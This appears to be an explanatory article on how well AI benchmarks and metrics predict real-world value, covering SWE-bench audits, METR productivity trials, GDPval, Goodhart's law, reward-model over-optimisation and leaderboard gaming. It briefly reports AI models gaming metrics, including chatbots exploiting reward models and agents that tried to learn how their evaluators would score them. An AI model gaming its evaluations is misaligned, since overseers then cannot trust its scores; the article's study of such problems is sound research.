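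A common rule for the number of pupils in each group is 16σ²/Δ², where σ is the standard deviation of the marks and Δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. If σ is 15 points, the company needs 400 pupils per group to detect a difference of 3 points and 3,600 to detect 1 point. By the end of term, developers may have released newer models.

One trial also compares only one pair of models. To test the benchmark itself, the company has to repeat the trial with other pairs and count how often the higher-scoring model leads to better marks. Even five out of six would be weak evidence, because a coin would do at least that well 11% of the time. Most organisations therefore settle for cheaper methods, either tracking what happens after they deploy a model or building a benchmark that resembles the outcome.

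### Online experiments

Companies can easily run trials on their websites by showing two versions to random groups of visitors and recording what each group does. Ron Kohavi, who led experimentation at Microsoft, and his colleagues advise companies to agree first on an overall evaluation criterion, a measure or weighted combination of measures that can change measurably during an experiment and predicts whether the company will meet its long-term goals. The company also chooses guardrail measures, such as loading time and crash rate, which a new version must not make worse even if it improves the criterion.

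The 2012 paper *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* describes a case in which short-term measures improved while the change worked against the long-term goal. A bug in an experiment made Microsoft's search engine, Bing, show some users very poor results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more ads because the ordinary results were worse.

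Splitting the first measure in two shows what went wrong:

queries per user = queries per session × sessions per user

A better search engine should lower the number of queries per session, because people find things faster, and raise the number of sessions per month, because they come back more often. Suppose a user makes 2 queries in each of 10 sessions a month, or 20 in total. If worse results raise this to 2.2 queries per session, the total rises to 22. If the user later stops using Bing for some searches and has only 8 sessions a month, the total falls to 17.6, but the experiment may end before that happens.

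Kohavi and colleagues recommended sessions per user as the main criterion. This metric is closer to what Bing wanted but harder to measure precisely. They found that running an experiment longer barely narrowed the metric's margin of error, because differences between light and heavy users also grow over time.

Another solution is to use a few long experiments to learn how short-term measures relate to the long-term outcome. In *Focusing on the Long-term* (2015), Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang did this for ads on Google. They showed some users more ads or worse ones for a long period, then showed everyone the same ads, and found that these users had learned to click less. A model based on such experiments let Google predict this effect from short-term data, and the company halved the number of ads on mobile searches. Such a model is reliable only for changes like those it was built on, so a model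 of how people react to ads can't predict how they will react to a chatbot's answers.

### A sepsis alarm in a new hospital

Outcomes are harder to obtain in hospitals, so an intermediate step is to test a model on patients its developer has never seen. The best-known example is a test of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, which makes medical records software, had reported an AUC-ROC of 0.76 to 0.83. In a 2021 paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Wong and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan from 2018 and 2019 and found an AUC-ROC of 0.63.

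Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays. At a threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model raised an alarm in 6,971 stays. It caught 843 of the sepsis cases and missed 1,709. Doctors would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. They had already recognised sepsis in many of the patients the model caught. Only 183 of these patients had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 alarms.

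Epic disputed the study's conclusions. In October 2022, STAT News reported that the company had overhauled the model. Epic changed the definition of sepsis, made the model rely less on doctors' orders for antibiotics, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. The original model had apparently learned to detect doctors' suspicion of sepsis. In a 2024 study in *NEJM AI*, its AUC-ROC was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, but close to 0.5, the score for random guessing, for predictions made before doctors had begun to act on a suspicion of sepsis.

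None of these studies measured whether the alarm saved lives. A 2022 study of TREWS, another sepsis alarm, at five US hospitals came closer. Among patients with sepsis whom TREWS flagged before treatment, those whose alarm a doctor confirmed within three hours had a death rate 3.3 percentage points lower than the others, after adjustment for how ill they were. The study did not randomize response times, so doctors who responded quickly may also have given better care in other ways.

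### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

A coding benchmark can closely resemble real programming work and still be a poor guide to how well a model does that work. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from 12 open-source projects, each based on a bug report or request that people had already resolved. The model gets the description and the old code, then writes a patch (a set of changes). It passes if the patch succeeds on hidden tests. OpenAI introduced this version in August 2024, after software engineers had screened 1,699 problems for unfair tests and vague descriptions.

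On 23 February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would stop reporting scores on it. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

| Fault | Share of audited problems | Example |
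|---|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular solution | 35.5% | The tests import a function by a name that the description never mentions |
| Tests check things nobody asked for | 18.8% | The description covers one bug, but the tests cover three |
| Other | 5.1% | |

OpenAI audited only problems that were hard for o3, and faulty problems are likely to be hard, so the share of faulty problems in the whole benchmark is probably lower than 59.4%. But the audit found 82 faulty problems, which is at least 16.4% of the full 500. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% were faulty.

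OpenAI's other reason was that models had been trained on the answers. It had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about the problems, and all three could reproduce details of some original fixes or descriptions. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a setting that the description doesn't mention, and GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it recalled the setting from the software's release notes. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points on the benchmark, more than the 6.0 points the best score had gained in the previous six months, when it rose from 74.9% to 80.9%.

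OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were also broken. Some tests were too strict, while others were so incomplete that unfinished work passed. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model scoring 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

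### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

Even a sound test checks only part of what a software project needs. Maintainers also want code that others can read and that doesn't break something else. In METR (2026), four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, without knowing who had written them. Nearly all the patches had passed the automatic tests.

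The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years earlier. They accepted only 68% of these, so a rejection doesn't always mean that a patch is bad. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. If the maintainers accepted a model's patches for 34% of the problems, its adjusted score would be 50%.

After this adjustment, the models' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the patches than when automatic tests did. Maintainers would not have accepted about half of the patches that passed the tests. Some had poor style, while others broke other code or didn't fix the problem. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of 95 problems and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality.

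The size of the adjustment is uncertain. With only 47 patches, the 68% figure has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. METR's published margins don't include this error. The models also had only one attempt, while a human developer would normally revise a rejected patch. METR says that better instructions might fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The study shows that the passing rate overstated how much finished work those models delivered, though they might have delivered more with feedback.

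One response is to build the maintainers' standards into the benchmark. Cognition, which sells coding agents, did this in June 2026 with FrontierCode, whose criteria come from more than 20 maintainers. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026) reports that the best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the hardest subset.

### Trials of developer speed

A maintainer may accept a patch that took a developer longer to write with AI than it would have taken by hand. METR tested this in a randomised trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The trial recruited 16 developers with an average of five years' experience on their projects. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and a random draw decided for each one whether they could use AI.

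They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). Economists and machine learning experts had predicted that AI would cut the time by nearly 40%.

Becker and colleagues fixed the list of tasks before the draw because AI can change what people count as output. A developer with AI may write longer code for the same function, or split one change into several, and appear more productive without achieving more. Researchers from MIT and the Wharton School later found large differences between such measures in data on more than 100,000 developers. According to IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?*, the use of coding agents that work alongside the developer led to these increases:

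| Measure | Increase |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 741% |
| Proposed changes to projects | 65% |
| Software releases | 20% |

A company that judged these tools by lines of code would greatly overestimate their benefit. The researchers attribute the gap to human bottlenecks, because people still have to review, test and approve the code before release.

METR's trial was expensive for its size, with roughly $74,000 in pay alone for about 490 hours of developers' work at $150 an hour. The result also soon became outdated because the models came from the first half of 2025. METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026). With AI, developers from the first trial took 18% less time on tasks (95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more).

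METR calls this very weak evidence about the size of the speedup, because the developers avoided working without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would cut the time on four of them by 80% and save no time on the rest. The true saving across all ten is 32%, but if she holds back those four from the trial, the measured saving is zero. METR had also reduced the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tried to correct for the missing tasks and developers, and estimated a speedup of 20% under assumptions that deliberately favoured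 AI.

METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, which would make it easier to keep people to the rules. It is also considering trials with fixed tasks, which would stop people from choosing tasks that suit the trial but would be less like their normal work. Time is only one outcome, however, and Nate Rush, who co-wrote the 2025 study, told Davison in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that there is no single right metric for productivity.

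### Asking people how much AI helps

Surveys are a cheaper alternative. In May, METR (2026) published a survey that asked 349 technical workers about speed and value separately. A researcher who builds an elaborate chart in an hour instead of a week has gained a lot of speed, but little value if nobody needed the chart. The median worker reported working 3 times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded.

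Even the lower figures may be too high. Seven people gave at least two answers of 10 times or more. METR could check the public work of two of them and judged that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who knew that developers in the first trial had misjudged their speed, reported smaller gains than any other group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample may also be unrepresentative.

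Another substitute is to have an AI judge read records of people's work with a coding agent and estimate how long each task would have taken without it. METR (2026) tried this in February on 5,305 records from seven of its staff and estimated time savings of 1.5 to 13 times. The judge's estimates replace a comparison group, so the method can't reveal a slowdown unless the judge estimates that the work would have been faster without the agent.

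The gap between reports and measurements was even wider at Anthropic. METR examined the company's internal data from August to October 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff with access to the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, but Anthropic's models were improving on benchmarks only 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the staff's answers very weak evidence, partly because faster individuals don't speed up a whole company to the same degree. METR says the 1.9 figure may also exaggerate the real improvement, because it comes from an index of tasks that are easy to check.

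### Measuring task length

Several benchmarks express scores in units that matter outside the test, such as hours or dollars, to bring them closer to real results. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's time horizon, which is based on how long tasks take people. The researchers timed skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and ran models on the same tasks. They then fitted an S-shaped curve relating a model's success rate to the logarithm of the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve crosses 50%. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025.

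The choice of success rate can change which model looks better, as METR's estimates from November and December 2025 show:

| | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 hours 42 minutes | 32 minutes |

The two curves cross at about 46 minutes, so GPT-5.1-Codex-Max should do slightly better on shorter tasks and Opus 4.5 on longer ones. A 50% horizon of four hours doesn't mean that a company can leave a model alone with four hours of work, since the model would fail about half the time on tasks of that length. The estimates are also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge it.

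Critics object that the tasks are tidier than real work, and that the people METR timed didn't know the code. In one check by Kwa and colleagues, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the projects' own maintainers. A "four-hour" task could therefore take an experienced employee less than an hour. Defenders reply that such errors affect all models similarly, so the growth of the horizon is more reliable than its level. Kwa and colleagues also found similar growth on the messier tasks in their set, though even these were tidier than most real work.

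### Comparing models with paid professionals

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on work that professionals do for a living. It covers 44 well-paid, mostly computer-based occupations from the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a price quote for a client. Other experts compared a model's work with a professional's, without being told which was which. In the first results, experts rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time. Claude Opus 4.1 was strongest on layout and appearance, while GPT-5 was strongest on accuracy, so an accountant might have preferred GPT-5 even though it ranked lower.

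Such grading is slow because each model needed 1,980 comparisons on a subset of 220 tasks, and each comparison took over an hour on average. OpenAI trained an AI judge as a cheaper substitute. It agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, but OpenAI still recommends human graders.

Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time a model would save. Suppose that an expert tries the model once, reviews the result, and does the whole task herself if the model's work isn't better than a professional's. Her expected time is

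M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the model's time, R is the review time, w is the model's win rate and H is the time she needs alone. For GPT-5, this is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes, compared with 404 minutes without the model:

| | Win rate | Speedup if she accepts everything unread | Speedup with review and redoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 times | 0.87 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 times | 1.08 times |
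| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 times | 1.12 times |

GPT-4o is the best of the three by the first measure but slows the expert down by the second. A model as fast as GPT-5 has to win about 28% of the time before it saves her any time. Even one that always won would make her only 3.6 times as fast, because she would still spend 109 minutes on the review. The formula may underestimate the time saved, since she might only need to correct a weak draft. But it also ignores the damage a very bad answer can do. Experts called about 3% of GPT-5's losing answers catastrophic, for example because they could cause physical harm.

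Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, object that GDPval's tasks come with all the necessary information and allow no questions. At work, people often have to find out what a client wants. In OpenAI's own experiment, GPT-5 did worse when the instructions were less than half as long, which supports the objection. Brand and Burnham still expect progress on GDPval to go along with real usefulness, mainly for assistants that do separate tasks under supervision. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro won or tied 74% of its comparisons. OpenAI has since built an internal successor, GDPval v2, whose tasks outsiders can't examine. IBTimes UK reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra.

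### Whole freelance projects

When GPT-5.2 Pro scored 74%, the best score on another benchmark of paid work, the Remote Labor Index, was 4%. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already completed, in fields such as animation, architecture and product design. The projects took people 29 hours on average, compared with 7 for GDPval's tasks. The score, called the automation rate, is the share of projects in which human evaluators judge that the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's and that a reasonable client would accept it.

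The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In July 2026, The Decoder reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 16.1% for Claude Fable 5. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which announced the results, says that the newer models also had stronger scaffolding (the software around the model), so part of the rise may come from that.

The main objection to the early results was that the agents had poor working conditions. According to Brand and Burnham, the agents had one hour per project and little of the software that designers use. The organisers later gave them more time and software, but Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4%, so the conditions don't explain most of the failures.

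The organisers also report that evaluators agreed with each other more than 94% of the time, but two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree 95% of the time, because both would reject nearly everything. As more projects succeed, agreement on the borderline ones will matter more.

An automation rate counts every project equally, so it can also differ from the share of economic value a model could produce. The average project cost $633 but the median only $200, so a few large projects account for much of the money. If the 16% of projects that Fable 5 completed successfully were each worth about $200, they would make up only about 5% of the total value. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also define a dollars-earned score, which adds up the prices of completed projects. Neither score measures how much of all remote work AI could do, because the benchmark leaves out work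 that requires talking to clients or waiting for results.

### Trying models on one's own work

A buyer can avoid some of these problems by testing models on tasks from her own organisation. Epoch AI did this in November 2026 and found that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra both fell short of its standard for an employee. It was testing the models for its own work, so the tasks didn't need to represent anyone else's. Results on its research tasks are weak evidence of how well the models would do accounting or design elsewhere.

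User reactions can reveal problems that no benchmark covers. thezvi collected responses to GPT-6.2 Astra and found most of them negative, despite its high scores. Users complained that the model solves very hard problems but misjudges what they want. People who comment online are not a random sample, and their complaints don't show how much work the model gets done. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company has more to do to make its models pleasant to work with.

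## Keeping a metric informative once developers optimise for it

A metric that closely tracks real results can stop doing so once developers train and select models by it. The economist Charles Goodhart made the general point in 1975 that a statistical pattern usually breaks down when people try to use it to control something (*Embedded Agency*, 2019). The better-known wording, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, comes from a 1996 text by Keith Hoskin, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022).

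Neither wording explains why this happens. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant proposed four mechanisms in 2018, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. Two of the examples below come from Gao and colleagues, who studied reward models. A reward model learns to predict which of two answers people will prefer, and developers then train a chatbot to score highly on it.

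- Regressional: the proxy measures the target with some error, so the top scorer is partly good and partly lucky. A company that tests 20 versions of a chatbot on a small benchmark and picks the winner should expect a lower score on the next test.
- Extremal: the proxy and the target go together over the usual range but not beyond it. If longer answers were better in a reward model's training data, it may give higher scores to longer answers without limit. A chatbot trained on those scores then writes far too much, which Gao and colleagues had seen happen.
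- Causal: the proxy and the target go together only because something else affects both. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative.
- Adversarial: someone with a different goal manipulates the metric. A company may tune a model to the tastes of a leaderboard's voters, enter it in the ranking and release a different model.

A capable model could itself also manipulate a metric. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that their results might not hold for stronger models. In August 2026, METR reported that AI agents had tried to learn how their evaluators would score them.

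### How much of a winning score is luck

Suppose a developer picks the model with the highest proxy score from 100 candidates. Each score is the model's true quality plus independent noise. Quality and noise both follow a standard normal distribution, so the scores have a variance of 2. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 2.5 on average, so the highest score is about 2.5 × √2, or 3.5. Quality accounts for half of the variance, so on average it makes up half of any given score, and the chosen model's true quality is about 1.8. If the developer could measure quality directly, they would pick a model with a true quality of about 2.5 on average.

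In general, the expected quality of a candidate is its score multiplied by

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If the noise had nine times the variance of quality, the winner's quality would be only a tenth of its score. But picking a higher score would still mean picking higher quality on average, so the developer gains something from every extra candidate. This changes if the noise has heavy tails, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not negligible:

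| Candidates | Best proxy score, normal noise | Winner's quality, normal noise | Winner's quality, heavy-tailed noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.006 |

In the last column, the errors follow a standard Cauchy distribution, so about one in 32 is above 10. Ten candidates usually include no error that large, and selection still helps. A group of 100 includes about three, and because quality rarely goes above 3, the largest error almost always decides the winner. The winning score is above 46 half the time. The winner's quality is hardly better than that of a candidate picked at random. A bug that makes a grading program give huge scores to a few strange outputs would have a similar effect.

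*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies this dependence on the tails in general. The correlation between proxy and target fades very slowly among the highest scorers when the noise is normal, but can become negative when the noise follows a power law, so that further optimisation makes the target worse. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the noise is independent of quality. They find that dependence doesn't change the kind of effect when both have light tails, and give an example of over-optimisation when the noise has heavy tails. These results are hard to apply because developers seldom know how the largest errors of their metric are distributed, and such errors may not appear until developers optimise for the metric.

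A developer who does know the distribution can correct the scores with Bayes' rule, as *Embedded Agency* points out. In the normal example, the correction halves every score and leaves the order unchanged. In the Cauchy example, a candidate that scores 2.5 has an expected quality of about 0.75 and one that scores 46 has about 0.04, so the developer should pick the candidate with the lower score.

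### Experiments with reward models

Gao and colleagues measured over-optimisation in 2022. Human judgements were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its scores gold. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as proxies. They then optimised a language model against each proxy in two ways. With best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning instead trains the model itself to write answers with higher proxy scores.

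In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. The team related the gold score to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the optimised outputs have moved from those of the original model. For best-of-n sampling it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10.0 for 60,000. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gold score follows

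best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × ln d)

where α and β depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as high. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data for up to 1,000 answers, and then confirmed it with up to 60,000.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. More data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A penalty for moving away from the original model only stopped optimisation earlier and didn't improve the gold score at a given distance from that model, although the team warned that this finding might depend on their settings.

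Independent normal noise can't explain the fall in quality, since quality would then keep rising with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to the extremal mechanism, in which the optimised answers became unlike those the proxies were trained on. The experiment also doesn't count the gold model's own mistakes, because its scores were used in place of human judgements and treated as the truth.

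*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model, also over-optimise. With GPT-4 as the judge, the formula for reinforcement learning fits their results too. Correcting for the length of answers did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), concludes that over-optimisation persists across training methods and in best-of-n selection.

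Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. Under simplifying assumptions, including normally distributed quality, they proved that the gain can't exceed

σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K the KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, and p the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given request. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.001, the logarithm is 6.4. The ceiling is then 3.6σ, and optimising beyond K = 6.4 can't raise it. Doubling the number of comparisons would raise it only to 3.8σ.

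They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable gold score, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve in ln M explained 99.0%, so the evidence for steeply diminishing returns is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. They only selected or reweighted existing answers and used no human judgements, so the law still needs to be tested on models in training.

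### Translation systems tuned to metrics

Translation offers evidence with real human ratings. Some developers use a metric such as COMET as a reward in training, or to choose among candidate translations. At WMT25, the 2025 translation contest, Lavie and colleagues checked whether this had distorted their comparison of metrics. They repeated the system-level test on only those systems that they considered highly unlikely to be tuned to a metric. These were mainly general-purpose language models and public translation services, so the choice seems to rest on the type of system and not on a check of how each developer had trained it. The scores are soft pairwise accuracies:

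| Metric | All systems | Systems unlikely to be tuned |
|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.756 |
| Sentinel that sees only the translation | 0.572 | 0.684 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| GPT-4.1 as a judge | 0.849 | 0.840 |

COMET's agreement with people was much higher on the selected systems, while chrF's hardly changed, so chrF's lead over COMET shrank from 0.080 to 0.016. Tuning may therefore explain most of COMET's poor result that year.

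The sentinel makes this less certain. Developers have little reason to tune a system to it, yet it improved more than COMET when systems were left out. Perhaps tuning to COMET also raises the sentinel's scores, since both use the same kind of language model and were trained on WMT's human grades. But leaving out systems changes which pairs a metric has to order, and the remaining pairs may have been easier for trained metrics. A cleaner test would be to train one system with and without COMET as a reward and have people rate both versions.

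One contestant shows what tuning can do to a ranking. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, report that Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but did considerably worse with human raters. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall. The scores for English into Egyptian Arabic, from *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025), suggest why:

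| Metric | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi-XL (trained) | 0.658 | 0.552 |
| XCOMET-XL (trained) | 0.388 | 0.267 |
| MetricX-24 (trained, closer to 0 is better) | −5.7 | −7.6 |
| GPT-4.1 (AI judge) | 75.0 | 84.5 |
| Command A (AI judge) | 76.3 | 79.5 |

All three trained metrics ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT above Gemini, while both AI judges ranked Gemini higher. Tuning a system to trained metrics would produce this kind of disagreement. The combined ranking gave all five equal weight, so Shy-hunyuan-MT came out ahead. Still, with 7 billion parameters, it was the strongest entry in the category for small models built from public data.

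### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Developers can also optimise for a leaderboard by choosing what to submit. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed 2 million comparisons of 243 models on Chatbot Arena, which rates models by visitors' blind votes. They found that some companies could test many unreleased versions and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. The researchers disclose that many of them work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard.

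The same model, entered twice under different names to show the role of chance, scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. In a simulation, choosing the best of many versions raised the rating, but the paper is inconsistent about the gain, giving it as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

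LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated gain depends on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions vary, and that the ratings of the two identical models have overlapping margins of error. It calculated that the luckiest of 50 identical entries with 3,000 votes each gains about 11 points, and said that this advantage disappears as new votes come in. It also said that any company may test unreleased models, under a policy that has been public since March 2024.

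The estimate of 11 points is plausible. A rating based on 3,000 votes against equally good opponents has a standard error of about 6 points. The highest rating among 50 identical entries is on average 2.2 standard errors too high, which comes to 14 points.

But versions of a model usually do differ. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note defending the leaderboard, separates the luck in a score from real differences between versions, and argues that a benchmark should help companies find their best version. Suppose the versions' true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points. Choosing the best of 27 would then add about 40 points, and new votes would not remove this gain, because voters do prefer that version. Users benefit if voters prefer it for its more accurate answers, but if its answers are only longer and more cheerful, the company has gained votes without improving quality.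 The software developer Simon Willison wrote that the leaderboard's first replies failed to address this selective publication, which he considers an incentive to game the ranking.

Singh and colleagues also tested whether data from the site help a developer score well. They trained three versions of a model on the same amount of data, with different shares from Chatbot Arena:

| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
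|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

ArenaHard consists of 500 requests from the site, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The win rate on ArenaHard more than doubled, while the MMLU score stayed about the same. LMArena fairly objects that an AI judge graded ArenaHard, so the experiment doesn't show how much human votes would change. The training may also have made the model better at handling such requests, which would be a real improvement for people who make them. Still, the experiment shows that a large gain on one test need not carry over to another.

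The release of Llama 4 in April 2025 shows how selection can mislead buyers. Meta announced that an "experimental chat version" of its Maverick model had scored 1417 on the leaderboard, which put it in second place (quoted in Willison, 2025). The downloadable version was a different model, according to a TechCrunch article quoted in Birchtree's *Meta got tricky with LLM benchmarks*. The leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the entry to please human voters (reproduced in Willison, 2025). The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the standard version then entered the ranking and came 32nd.

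The Decoder adds that the differences between models were often marginal, so the drop of 30 places looks worse than it was. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the released model 15th of the 101 it tracked at the time. The model available for download was capable, but it was a different version from the one that had come second.

### When rankings survive

A metric can stay informative even after years of optimisation. Researchers had tuned image classifiers to the same public ImageNet test images for years when Benjamin Recht and colleagues tested such models on new images for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They collected the new images by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, which Recht and colleagues attribute to slightly harder images, but the models stayed in largely the same order. Models that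 did better on the old images also did better on the new ones, by at least as large a margin. If researchers had mostly fitted quirks of the old images, the newer models would have lost much of their lead.

ImageNet's size is part of the explanation. On 50,000 images, a model with 75% accuracy has a standard error of 0.2 percentage points. Picking the highest-scoring of 1,000 equally good models would raise the reported accuracy by only 0.6 points, far less than accuracy improved in those years. Errors in accuracy also can't have heavy tails, because every image counts for at most one correct answer. And nearly everybody trained on the same images, so differences in training data rarely gave one model an advantage on the test.

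Language models often have such a head start, because their training data may contain the test questions, as with GSM8K, or the answers, as with SWE-bench Verified. A leak that adds five points to every model's score leaves the ranking unchanged, but one that adds ten points to a single model's score puts it ahead of models that are less than ten points better. The same applies to tuning for a metric. At WMT25, only some developers optimised for the metrics, so their scores were no longer comparable with the others'.

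A ranking is therefore most likely to remain valid if the test is large, the models learned from similar data, and developers put similar effort into raising their scores on the metric. It also helps if the easiest way to raise the score is to get better at the task. A classifier can hardly become more accurate on thousands of varied photographs without recognising more of them, but a chatbot can gain votes by writing longer answers.

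### What the evidence says about defences

Keeping a test private stops models from learning its answers. It does less to stop developers from choosing whichever version scores best, because each score gives them some information about the test. Chatbot Arena has no fixed answers to leak, but a developer with many versions could still choose the one that voters liked best. Its users' requests were also partly predictable, since Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of one month's requests reappeared word for word in the next.

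Limiting the number of entries reduces this problem. Singh and colleagues suggest allowing each company at most three unreleased versions at a time and not letting it withdraw scores. The best score among three identical entries is on average 0.85 standard errors too high, compared with 2.0 for the best of 27. If every score were public, readers could also correct for this themselves. LMArena promised a weaker measure, which marks a released model's score as provisional until it has 2,000 new votes if the company tested more than ten versions in parallel. The new votes remove the luck from the score, but the company still benefits from having tried more versions. LMArena's policy also restricts the ranking to generally available models, which directly addresses the Llama 4 problem (LMArena, 2025).

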